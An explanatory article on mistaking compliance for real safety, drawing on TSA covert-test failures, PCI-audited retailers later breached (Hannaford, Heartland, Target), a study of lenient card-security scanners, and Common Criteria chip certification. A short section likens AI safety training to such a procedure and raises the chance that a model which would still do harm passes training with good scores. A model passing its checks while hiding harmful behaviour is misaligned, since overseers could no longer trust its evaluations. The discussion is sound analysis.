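# Compliance and certification mistaken for actual safety or security

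## What a certificate says and what people take it to mean

A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that an organisation, product or process met a standard when the assessor examined it. A standard is a published list of requirements, such as the payment-card industry's rules for shops that handle card numbers or aviation authorities' rules for aircraft. Compliance means meeting those requirements, whether or not that improves safety. Most people who depend on certified organisations and products cannot inspect them, so they rely on the certificate and often take it to mean more than the assessor found. Certified organisations and machines have later failed in the way the standard was meant to prevent. For example, thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, soon after it had passed a payment-card audit.

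In the audit behind a certificate, an auditor reads policies and logs, interviews staff, checks the settings on a sample of systems, and compares the findings with the list of requirements. Every certificate also has a scope, meaning the systems, versions, uses and period it covers. Suppose a company's certificate covers its payment servers, running one version of their software, for the year to March. If an intruder gets in through an employee's laptop, or exploits a fault introduced by an update in April, the attack is outside the scope and the auditor made no mistake. Readers can usually find the scope in the certificate or the report behind it, but not in the logo on the company's website.

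Readers of a certificate want assurance, which is justified confidence that the system has some property, such as safety or security. Two kinds of evidence can support it. Process evidence shows that people carried out prescribed steps, for instance that the staff took the course and a manager signed the review. Outcome evidence shows how the system behaves, and is drawn from attacks, covert tests, measurements or accident records. The same exercise can supply either kind. When a standard requires a company to hire people to try to break in, an auditor may read what they found or may only check that the exercise took place. Engineers in some fields put both kinds of evidence into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

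Process evidence is easy to collect and somewhat useful, since trained staff probably do better than untrained ones. But it is relevant to safety only if the recorded steps work, and a record that someone took them cannot show whether they do.

### Screening at American airports

Airport screening is a good first example because screeners are both certified and tested on whether they catch weapons. Congress established the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 19 November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and the agency now screens passengers and bags at about 440 airports. *Aviation Security*, a September 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how screeners qualify. Before new recruits may screen anyone, the law requires them to spend 40 hours in the classroom and another 60 learning on the job, and to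 pass a set of certification tests. Each year afterwards, the TSA reviews their performance and recertifies that they can carry out its standard operating procedures. This review assesses how well screeners follow the procedures. The TSA and its overseers separately test whether weapons get through by sending people to checkpoints with them.

The badge that lets an airport worker into secure areas is also a kind of certificate, and it can mislead when a required check hasn't been done or when nobody has acted on the result. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that at about 20 airports the TSA failed to enforce its own rules, and some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices.

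John Roth was inspector general, or internal watchdog, of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. In *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee, Roth (2015) described how his office had the names of more than 900,000 airport workers compared with a government database on terrorism. The comparison found 73 people with terrorism-related codes who held active credentials. A code doesn't prove anything against a person, but the TSA had missed these people because policy between the agencies kept it from receiving all of the codes when it vetted workers, so its staff could follow the vetting procedure exactly and still not find them.

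### "Security theater"

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, introduced the phrase "security theater" in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). He told Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, that he invented it specifically to describe the TSA. The phrase spread quickly. *Security Theater*, Popik's entry on the history of the expression, reproduces a July 2007 news report in which Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, applied it to his own agency's confiscation of cigarette lighters, when the agency was about to drop its ban on them.

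Schneier's definition of security theater has changed slightly. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", while *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) limits it to measures that do nothing to improve security. The 2007 wording seems better, since a measure can be mostly for show and still do some good. His examples include the guards who check photo ID in office lobbies, though nobody has explained how that protects the building, and the National Guard troops whom the government posted at airports after September 11 with no bullets in their guns. Both definitions rest on the idea that security is a feeling as well as a reality, and that people can have either without the other.

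The word "theater" suggests that somebody is staging a show, which fits only some of the cases where people mistake compliance for safety. A screener who follows the manual or an auditor who works down a list may believe in the procedure completely.

### What the covert tests found

On 1 June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover DHS staff posing as passengers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). In one attempt the tester set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. A record of the steps taken would have looked good, because the alarm worked and the pat-down followed.

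The figure came from officials whom DHS had briefed on a classified report, and government officials confirmed it to CNN, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Roth gave no rate when he testified that November, because the results are secret. He was almost certainly describing the same tests, because the Council on Foreign Relations post *How Not to Red Team* (2016) attributes the 67 successes to his office's auditors. ABC wrote of dozens of airports, but Roth described eight, of different sizes, some with private screeners. The results were consistent at all eight. He attributed the failures to a combination of technology, procedures and human error, and said his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing".

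Roth said the testers in the 2015 round were auditors from his office without any special knowledge or training, anticipating the complaint that such tests are unfairly hard. John Pistole, who ran the TSA in 2013, had told Congress that the testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the protocols were and could hide things as no real attacker could. That may have been a fair objection to earlier rounds.

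Roth listed covert tests from 2011, 2012 and 2014 that had also found significant vulnerabilities, and said that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009 despite more than $550 million of investment. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), the official summary of another round of tests, reports vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but again gives no failure rate. Kerley and Cook's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017) cites a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time, and that 80% was "in the ballpark". CBS News put the failure rate at more than 70%, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *TSA agents routinely fail to spot threats, federal investigation finds*. If those figures are right, the checkpoints had improved since 2015 and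 were still missing most of what the testers carried, though outsiders cannot tell whether the two rounds were equally difficult. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reports that tests of checked baggage found vulnerabilities again.

The inspector general's office issued its report on a further round of checkpoint tests on 1 November 2025. Its findings are classified too, but CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, from March 2026, reports that investigators had asked whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear well enough to support the 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, testified that the department had implemented all of the recommendations. The inspector general wrote in March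 that he had received no written or oral evidence of this, and his office still listed the recommendations as "open and unresolved".

Covert tests can also be wrong, and mostly they overstate performance. According to GAO, the TSA decided in 2015 that one of its testing programmes had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably higher than screeners' real performance. Its replacement had a similar problem. For *Aviation Security* (2019), GAO reviewed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. Testers from TSA headquarters ran some of them, and the airports' own TSA staff ran others using the same scenarios. At checkpoints, the airport staff recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters testers in every six-month period, by more than the TSA's own tolerance. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed well enough.

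When the auditors watched the tests, they found that screeners could often tell they were being tested, which likely inflated the detection rates. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they ran. At another, a screener explained that colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. In 2009, as Defense Daily reported, the inspector general found that a message on a TSA network had given away covert testers' descriptions and methods. Each quarter, the TSA sent the rates from the airport-run tests to the White House budget office as its measure of how well screeners detect threats.

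The programme that GAO criticised tested only whether screeners followed existing procedures, while a separate TSA office tested the whole system, including equipment and procedures. A screener could pass the programme's test by following a procedure that let a weapon through.

### The case for visible screening

Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation and lead author of a textbook on airport security, rejects the word "theater" for passenger screening. He told Rahmanan that screening deters attackers, and that deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. His example is the US government's introduction of universal screening of passengers and bags in January 1973. Hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Screening does not explain the whole drop, because the United States and Cuba, where many hijackers had been heading,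 also agreed that February to prosecute or return them. But the screening of 1973 was primitive, so if it caused even part of the drop, a checkpoint can be useful without being very good.

Schneier grants much of this. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), he repeated his 2008 argument that screeners need only be good enough. An attacker caught with a gun faces arrest and the end of the plot, so a decent chance of detection should deter him. But the size of the 2015 failure rate alarmed Schneier. With a 95% failure rate, he wrote, "you can build a plot around sneaking something past the TSA". So deterrence depends on what attackers believe about the detection rate, and after June 2015 they could read that rate in the news.

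Defenders of the TSA also point out that the checkpoint is only one layer of security. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), a statement to the House of Representatives, counts 20 layers, including dogs, baggage screening and air marshals. This is a fair point about any single test. Schneier himself thinks that flying has become safer since 2001, but he mainly credits reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who now know to fight back. Price replies that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and that attackers may bring guns or explosives this time; a locked cockpit door certainly does not protect against a bomb in the cabin.

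Reassurance is also a benefit, and in *Beyond Fear* Schneier warned readers "not to minimize its value", in a passage that TechTarget's *What is security theater?* quotes. He developed the point in the 2007 essay, using the example of a maternity ward that put electronic ankle bracelets on newborn babies. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000 births, so the bracelets could prevent very little. But mothers worried more than the danger justified when staff took their babies away for tests, and a cheap bracelet brought their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier defended the troops with empty guns in the same way, because a frightened public needed to hear that it could fly.

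That defence applies only when people feel less safe than they are. If they already feel safe enough, more reassurance makes them feel safer than they are, and he thinks politicians and companies usually use it this way. A certificate that calms the customers of a badly protected firm harms them, because they stop asking questions.

### How much a pass is worth

All these cases turn on one inference: the organisation completed the procedure, so the system is safe. Put so baldly it is plainly invalid, yet a completed procedure is usually *some* evidence of safety. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much:

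posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

The prior odds are the odds that the system is safe before anyone hears the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds, however long or expensive the procedure was.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 80% of firms in some industry are secure, which makes the prior odds 4 to 1. An audit exists which 95% of secure firms pass, but 70% of insecure firms pass it too, because it looks mainly at their paperwork. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and the odds rise to about 5.4 to 1. A customer who was 80% confident in a firm should now be about 84% confident. Now suppose a harder test, which secure firms pass just as often but only 10% of insecure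 firms survive. The ratio is 9.5, the odds become 38 to 1, and confidence rises to about 97%. The same sums for 1,000 such firms, 800 of them secure:

| | Secure firms that pass | Insecure firms that pass | Secure share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork audit | 760 | 140 | 84% |
| Harder test | 760 | 20 | 97% |

Failing the paperwork audit cuts confidence that a firm is secure from 80% to 40%, because only 40 secure firms fail it, against 60 insecure ones. An easy audit can therefore be a reasonable way to catch the worst firms, even though passing it is a poor reason to trust a firm. Passing a second time adds little if the second auditor reads the same documents, since most of the insecure firms that passed once will pass again.

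People seldom know P(pass if unsafe), the number that matters most. To measure it for an audit, someone would have to send auditors to firms already known to be insecure and count how many pass. Covert tests measure it for an airport checkpoint. If 67 of 70 people with hidden weapons get through, and practically all harmless passengers do, then getting through multiplies the odds that a passenger is harmless by 70/67, or about 1.04. With only 70 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly have been as high as 12%, but even that would raise the multiplier only to about 1.14.

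The deterrence argument is compatible with this calculation, because deterrence changes the prior odds. If screening persuades would-be attackers to stay at home, any given passenger is more likely to be harmless, even though the checkpoint hardly distinguishes attackers from other passengers. A standard might work the same way if firms tighten their security before the auditor arrives. Certified firms could then be safer than others even though the audit itself is weak, and counting breaches and accidents is the way to find out whether they are.

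### Safety training as a completed procedure

Safety training for artificial intelligence invites the same inference. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. At that stage it may continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would a request for a recipe. Its developer then puts it through safety training, which is meant to make it refuse harmful requests and act as the developer intends. Typically, the developer adjusts the model's internal numerical settings so that it imitates examples of good answers, including refusals. People or other models then score its answers, and further adjustments make the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developer ends up with a record of which stages ran, on how many examples, and the final scores. It can truthfully report that the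 model completed its safety training, much as the TSA can report that a screener did the 100 hours and passed the tests. How far that should raise anyone's confidence depends again on the denominator, here the chance that a model which would still do harm in use comes through the same training with the same good scores.

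## Retailers breached after passing payment-card audits

Payment cards are one of the few fields where outsiders can learn something about how often insecure companies pass security audits. Several large companies lost millions of card numbers within months of passing the card industry's audit, and Congress made some of the people responsible explain how this happened. Researchers later built a web shop with known faults and hired commercial services to certify it, which comes closer to measuring directly how often insecure businesses pass.

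### The standard and its assessors

The audits check companies against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Each of the big card companies used to have its own security rules. In September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain a single set, according to testimony by the council's general manager, Bob Russo, at a hearing on 31 March 2009 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2009).

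The standard's twelve main requirements apply to everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. Among other things, companies must run firewalls, change default passwords, limit who can access card data, encrypt it when it crosses public networks, review their logs, test their systems and plan for a breach. Russo said the most basic rule is not to keep the sensitive data from a card's magnetic stripe, which criminals need to make a counterfeit. He counted more than 225 detailed requirements and 525 testing criteria under the twelve headings.

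The council writes the standard but does not check whether anybody meets it. A retailer has to satisfy the bank that handles its card payments, and the card companies can fine the retailer or stop it from taking their cards. The retailer has up to three ways to show that it complies. A Qualified Security Assessor, from a firm that the council has trained and approved, audits the retailer on site. An Approved Scanning Vendor uses automated tools to probe the retailer's internet-facing systems from outside. The retailer also fills in a self-assessment questionnaire.

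The checks a shop needs depend on its size. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, summarise the rules, which vary a little between card brands. Every merchant must complete the questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan. Merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year also need the on-site assessor, and those with 1 to 6 million may need one. Smaller merchants, including most online shops, do not.

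The standard has gone through several versions since the breaches described here. The PCI Security Standards Council retired version 4.0 at the end of 2024, as it had announced in *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*, leaving version 4.0.1 as the only active one. According to Bolton's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Requirements* (2026), that version was still current in April 2026, and all of its requirements have been mandatory since 31 March 2025.

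### Hannaford, certified during the theft

Hannaford Bros., a supermarket chain based in Maine, passed its payment-card security assessment in 2007 and again in February 2008. Between 7 December 2007 and 10 March 2008, thieves took about 4.2 million credit and debit card numbers from its network, according to Digital Transactions' *Hannaford Bros. Was in Compliance with PCI When Hacked*. Representative Yvette Clarke, who chaired the 2009 hearing, cited documents obtained by the committee showing that Hannaford received its new certificate on 28 February 2008, a day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network.

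The thieves had put malware on servers at every store in the chain. According to Supermarket News, it collected card numbers as they travelled from the checkout PIN pad across Hannaford's private network to a central computer. Hannaford encrypted the data for only part of that trip, which the standard allowed because it required encryption only on public networks. The company also said it did not store card numbers, so it seems to have obeyed the most basic rule.

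Avivah Litan, a payment security analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digital Transactions that thieves were going after data in transit because more shops had stopped storing it. If she was right, the rule against storage had worked, and the thieves had moved on to something the standard did not yet cover. Joe Majka, Visa's head of fraud control, made a similar claim for the rule at the hearing, saying that thieves who broke into a company had once been able to take up to five years of old card data, but that this no longer happened.

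Hannaford lost its certification as soon as the breach came to light. It then began encrypting card numbers from the PIN pad onward and set up round-the-clock monitoring for intruders, managed by IBM. The encryption, at least, went beyond what its assessor had asked for.

Russo told the hearing that the standard did not require encryption everywhere because a company that followed the rest of it "religiously" did not need it, and many merchants could not afford it. He later added that more than 350 organisations had commented on the standard in 2007 and none had asked for it. Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the craft-supplies chain Michaels, thought the standard should have required it long before. His company encrypted card numbers on its private network but had to decrypt them at headquarters because the banks would not accept encrypted transactions. Cost is a legitimate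 reason to leave something out of a standard, but a company can then meet the standard in full and still have a security hole that the standard's writers knew about, and customers who see the certificate have no way to know about it.

### Heartland and the missing data centre

Heartland Payment Systems processes card payments for shops, so a single break-in there can expose the customers of thousands of merchants. Visa publishes a list of processors that have passed an assessment. A copy dated 11 February 2009, posted to the BreachExchange mailing list, shows that the security firm Trustwave validated Heartland on 30 April 2008. The theft began soon afterwards, perhaps in May according to Dark Reading, or around June according to *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) in the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*. The thieves took about 130 million card records, more than three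 times as many as were later stolen from Target.

Heartland still appeared on the February list, with an asterisk showing it was under review. *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009) reports that Visa had removed it by 12 March. Visa also removed RBS WorldPay, an Atlanta processor that Trustwave had passed in July 2008. About three months after that assessment, criminals hacked the company and used stolen data to take more than $9.4 million from cash machines around the world in 12 hours.

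Bob Carr, Heartland's chief executive, told the *Star Tribune* that Trustwave's report on his company was full of "glaring errors". He said the assessors had certified the company without knowing that one of its data centres existed. Carr had an obvious interest in blaming Trustwave. But he also said that even a proper assessment would probably not have stopped the thieves, which is easier to believe because it does not help his case.

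The newspaper found at least six companies besides Target that were breached after clean reviews from Trustwave. A former Trustwave assessor said that he did about one assessment a week, and that bonuses for volume could add $30,000 to $50,000 to a salary of $100,000. Trustwave declined to comment. The assessed company usually picks and pays its assessor, so a fast and lenient firm has a commercial advantage. The same arrangement applies to SOC 2 reports, the audits software companies use to reassure their customers. Still, Trustwave had done thousands of audits, and most were not followed by any known problem. Because Trustwave was the largest firm in the business, and Visa and MasterCard keep the lists of merchants and their assessors secret, these seven cases cannot show that it was worse than its rivals.

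### Target, from the contractor's password to the ignored alarms

Target's breach is the best documented of the three. The fullest account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and outside experts' analyses while Target was still investigating, so some of the steps it describes are informed guesses. On the day the report was released, Target's chief financial officer confirmed the outline in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014).

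In September 2013, Trustwave certified Target, which according to Mulligan meant that the company met about 300 requirements. Around the same time, attackers sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and got the password it used to log in to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. Fazio's only known protection against malware was the free version of a program that is meant for home users and does not monitor a computer in real time.

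The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November. Nobody has fully explained how they got from a contractor's billing portal to the cash registers, but a former member of Target's security team thought the portal was probably not completely isolated from the rest of the network. The attackers may also have used a default account that came with management software. Between 15 and 28 November they tested their malware on a few registers, and by 30 November it was on most of Target's registers. It read card numbers from each register's memory just before they were encrypted, so even the remedy Hannaford adopted might not have helped. Visa had published two warnings about this technique earlier that year.

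To get the stolen card numbers out, the attackers installed more malware on an internal Target server on 30 November and updated it around midnight on 2 December. Target's intrusion-detection system, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert each time. It could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. Antivirus software had flagged the same server a few days before. Over the next two weeks, the attackers sent out 11 gigabytes of data in plain text, some of it to a server in Russia. They sent it mostly during business hours, presumably to hide it in ordinary traffic. Target found out on 12 December, when the Justice Department called. By then the thieves had been collecting card numbers for about two weeks. In total they took about 40 million card numbers, as well as names, addresses and other details of up to 70 million customers. By November 2014 the breach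 had cost Target $248 million, of which it expected insurers to cover $90 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

The standard addressed nearly every step, at least on paper. The requirement numbers below are from version 2.0, which applied at the time:

| Step in the attack | What the standard required | Why it did not stop the attack |
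|---|---|---|
| Logging in with Fazio's password | A second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks (8.3) | The billing system did not count as part of the payment network |
| Moving towards the registers | Access controls for all users (7.2); no unneeded default accounts (2.1) | Unknown; the default account is an outside theory |
| Putting malware on the registers | Monitoring of critical system files for changes (11.5) | Unknown; the assessor had passed Target weeks earlier |
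| Setting off alarms | Review of security logs and investigation of anything odd (10) | Staff saw the alerts and did not act on them |

The contractor's login raises the question of what the audit covered. Target told investors that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The billing portal was outside that portion, and a former manager said that Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof of identity. The attackers still got from the portal into the payment-card network. Either the boundary was in the wrong place in September, or somebody opened a path through it in the following weeks. The first seems more likely, but no published evidence settles it. Anyone who thought the certificate covered Target's whole network would have overlooked the part where the attack began.

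Target may well have complied in how it handled the alarms. Mulligan said that its systems logged more than a billion events a day, software reduced these to a few hundred, and security staff reviewed those and opened dozens of cases. The events they reviewed included some of the intruders' activity. As one innocent explanation, the Senate staff suggest that people might have dismissed the FireEye alert if the system raised alarms often, because the alert had the generic name "malware.binary". An assessor can check that a company has a team that reviews alerts every day, but it is much harder to check whether the team will recognise the alert that matters without staging an attack and watching the response.

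### Was any breached company compliant?

Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, responded in a speech on 19 March 2009 that "no compromised entity to date has been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach (Visa, 2009). Russo and Majka told the House subcommittee the same thing twelve days later. Majka added that in every case Visa had reviewed, gaps in the controls that the standard requires were "major contributors" to the breach, and that the thieves had used simple ways in that the standard would have blocked.

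This is partly reasonable, because an assessment describes a company on the days when the assessor was there. The company can stop complying the following week if it adds a server, delays a software update or stops reading its logs. Russo compared this to a fire insurance inspection that finds working smoke detectors, three months before the house burns down and the batteries turn out to be dead. The fire does not show that smoke detectors are useless, or even that the inspector made a mistake. Congressman Ben Ray Luján replied that somebody should have been checking the batteries in between, which Russo considered the merchant's job.

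A lapse after the audit does not explain the Hannaford breach, because the malware had been collecting card numbers since December and the company was certified at the end of February. Either Hannaford complied with the standard while thieves were in its network, or the assessor certified a company that was failing it. Heartland was breached a few weeks after its certification and Target about two months after, which is enough time for a company to fall out of compliance. But the data centre that Carr described and the contractor's portal at Target were probably already there on the day of the audit.

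A more general problem is that investigators judge a company's compliance again after a breach, when they know where the thieves got in and have hundreds of requirements to choose from. The breach instructions from Visa (2010) include a section on this reassessment. Suppose a careful company meets each of 300 requirements 99% of the time, independently of the others. On a given day, the chance that it meets all of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So a determined investigator will nearly always find a violation, whether or not the company was breached. Target told investors that it expected an adverse verdict because breached companies almost always get one.

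If every breach leads to a finding of non-compliance, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. The claim that compliant companies do not get breached is then true by definition and doesn't help a shop judge its risk. Majka's stronger claim, that the missing controls helped cause the breach, could be tested by naming the missing control and asking whether it would have stopped the thieves. But when Clarke asked exactly how Heartland had fallen short, Visa cited a confidentiality agreement and suggested that she ask Heartland, and Russo answered the same question by talking about snapshots and films.

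The industry's side has some independent support. Vijayan (2015), who notes that the argument sounds circular, reports preliminary findings from three years of assessments by Verizon, which audits large firms in more than 30 countries. None of the breached companies in the study had fully complied at the time. But fewer than a third of all the companies Verizon had validated were still fully compliant less than a year later, so more than two-thirds of breached companies would be non-compliant even if compliance made no difference. Vijayan does not say how many breached companies there were. If there were five, the chance that all would be non-compliant anyway is at least 13%; if there were ten, it drops to about 2%. The finding suggests that the standard is useful, but how strongly is unclear, and investigators looking harder after a breach may also have affected it.

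Critics of the standard cannot show that it fails just by listing certified companies that lost card data. By 2009, about 90% of large American merchants had validated their compliance. Even if certification halved a merchant's risk of a breach, which would be a very good result for any security measure, certified companies would still make up about 82% of the breached ones. Testing whether the standard works would require comparing breach rates between similar companies with and without the certificate.

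Clarke asked whether anybody had done so. Russo said that the council did not keep statistics on breaches, and Majka said that nobody knew how many breaches the standard had prevented. In a later written answer, Russo pointed out that card fraud rates were at historic lows while card use was growing. That is some evidence about outcomes, but Visa was also running software to spot suspicious transactions, and it is impossible to tell from the fraud rate how much each contributed. Clarke had more direct figures for a rival approach, cards with a chip and a PIN. After Britain began moving to them, losses on the transactions concerned fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46% in 2007, because criminals used the counterfeit cards in countries without chip readers.

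By 2014 the council had changed its language. After the Target breach, its spokesman told the *Star Tribune* that "compliance does not equal security" and called the standard a floor, not a ceiling. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full House committee, had made the same point as a criticism at the 2009 hearing, in almost the same words.

### A web shop with 35 planted faults

Rahaman and colleagues avoided the argument about breached companies by building a shop they knew to be insecure and trying to get it certified. Their results give a rough value for the number needed for the Bayes calculation. They started from OpenCart, a free program that real merchants use, and planted 35 faults that the standard covers. Six of these, such as storing customers' card numbers unencrypted in the database, are invisible from outside. A scanning service could in principle detect the other 29, and as the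 researchers read the rules, a shop must fix 26 of those to pass. The shop had a working checkout connected to a dummy payment system, and it was online only during the scans.

The team ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the council's approved list. Each scanner first examined the shop with every fault in place. The researchers then repaired only what that scanner insisted on and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. What was still wrong at that point is what the scanner was willing to certify. All six certified the shop with serious faults remaining. The researchers had to keep the companies anonymous, because some forbid customers to publish test results. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's system, so the two share a row:

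| Scanner | On the approved list | Price | Faults found, of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

The scanners could not detect many of the remaining faults. Both login pages were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site runs them. None of the six scanners detected either flaw. Majka had told Congress ten years earlier that criminals commonly got into companies through this kind of attack on their websites. The scanners had evidently searched for faults, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers also ran four general-purpose website scanners, which are not tied to the card standard,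 and only one of them found one of the two flaws. So detecting these flaws is partly a hard technical problem, which a certification firm could not solve just by being stricter.

Leniency explains other cases. All six scanners noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a repair. The others noted it as minor and issued the certificate. Scanners 1 and 4 found 17 faults and did not require repairs for seven. The researchers conclude in the body of their paper that five of the six scanners broke the council's guidelines, but they write in the abstract that none fully complied. Scanner 2 was clearly the best and required repairs for everything it found, though it raised one false alarm when it mistook the shop's currency selector for a security hole.

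To get on the council's list of approved scanners, a scanning company pays a fee and has to find faults in a test site that the council supervises. When the researchers sent in their results, the council passed the paper to the firms that host the test sites. It also said that it already removes or warns scanners after complaints, and that it keeps changing the test sites so that companies cannot learn the answers. That worry seems sensible, because a scanner that has learned to find the faults on one site can pass the test and miss the same sort of fault elsewhere.

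The experiment tested only six services, a small sample, and because two of them shared a system, it covers only three approved ones. More importantly, the researchers did not test on-site audits, which would have required an assessor's cooperation. Assessors like Trustwave visit the largest companies and can see inside their networks, so these results are weak evidence about the checks that Heartland and Target passed. The results apply to the much larger number of small online shops, which need only the scan and the questionnaire.

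The questionnaire does not make up for the limits of scanning, because a scanner can check few of the answers. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions. By the researchers' count, 271 concern company policies and what the company's software can do, and nobody can verify those answers automatically from outside. A scanner can check 31 of the other 69. For the rest, a bank has to trust the shop to be honest and to understand its own systems. The researchers found no direct legal penalty in the United States for answering untruthfully, although the card companies may fine a shop found noncompliant after a breach.

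### What the researchers found on 1,203 real sites

If scanners pass a shop with this many faults, real shops should have them too. In May 2019 the team checked 1,203 websites that take card payments. Of these, 810 came from lists of popular sites in ten categories, and the rest came from the top and bottom of a ranking of the million most visited sites. To avoid attacking other people's shops, the team tested for only 17 of the planted faults, which they could check with a few ordinary requests. They found at least one fault on 94% of the sites. On 86%, or 1,031 sites, they found at least one that, by their reading, should have disqualified the shop from certification.

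The 86% figure depends a good deal on one fault. On 760 sites, a page loaded a script from another company's server without checking it for tampering. A thief who alters such a script can copy card numbers as customers type them. But only one of the six scanners had flagged this fault in the planted shop, and the researchers scored its severity themselves, so a scanning company might disagree in good faith that it is disqualifying. The paper also reports that 520 sites had two or more disqualifying faults. Those sites would still fail if the script check were dropped, so the share of failing sites would be at least 43%.

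Other faults are harder to dispute. The researchers found 169 sites that did not redirect visitors from an unencrypted connection to an encrypted one, 112 with outdated remote-access software and 59 whose database port was open to the internet. Almost half of those 59 were among the 105 sites from the bottom of the ranking. None of the 59 accepted the default password, and the researchers found no browsable directories, another planted fault, on any site. The real shops were in much better condition than the shop with the planted faults.

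Nobody outside the banks knows which of the 1,203 sites held a valid certificate. The researchers assumed that most did, since a shop has to show its bank that it complies in order to take cards. That is plausible, but the researchers also mention that some banks may not read the quarterly reports, or may let shops carry on without sending any. In that case the faults would show weak enforcement by banks rather than bad scanning, though the risk to customers would be much the same.

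The survey dates from version 3.2.1 of the payment-card standard. According to Bolton, the main changes for small businesses in version 4.0.1 include tighter rules for payment pages and authenticated scanning, in which the scanner logs in to the systems it examines. The payment-page rules cover the part of a shop where a tampered script does the most harm, and a scanner with a login can detect things that an outside scan cannot. Rahaman and colleagues published the code for their faulty shop, so anyone could test whether it still passes for about $1,200 in scanning fees, the cost of the original experiment.

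## Infineon's certified security chips

The services that passed the faulty web shop charged at most about $3,000 a year and never saw inside the systems they certified. Security chips get a much more serious examination, in which skilled laboratories attack the chip with specialist equipment. This can take months or years and cost the maker hundreds of thousands of dollars. Infineon, a German company and one of the three largest makers of such chips, has put its products through this process dozens of times. Outside researchers still found two serious flaws in its cryptographic code, ROCA in 2017 and EUCLEAK in 2024. Certified products can therefore fail even when the assessment is expensive and careful.

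### How Common Criteria works

The certification process follows Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security that governments have used since about 2000. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *sec-certs*. The vendor writes a document describing its product and its security claims, usually starting from a template for that kind of product. It then hires a licensed laboratory to test the claims. A national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issues the certificate. The claims and a summary of the results are public, but the laboratory's methods and detailed findings usually stay confidential.

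Assurance levels run from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the evaluators demanded more evidence that the claimed protections work, not that the product has more of them. Each level includes requirements for design documents, testing, version control and vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory looks for ways to break the product. Vulnerability analysis also has its own scale, from 1 to 5. A plus sign, as in "level 5+", means that the vendor met some requirements beyond those for that level.

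Much of the evidence concerns how the vendor developed the product, though the laboratory's attacks also test the product itself. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the main assumption is that a correct process will most likely produce a secure product. At high levels the vendor must verify its specification mathematically, but nobody has to verify mathematically that the code follows it.

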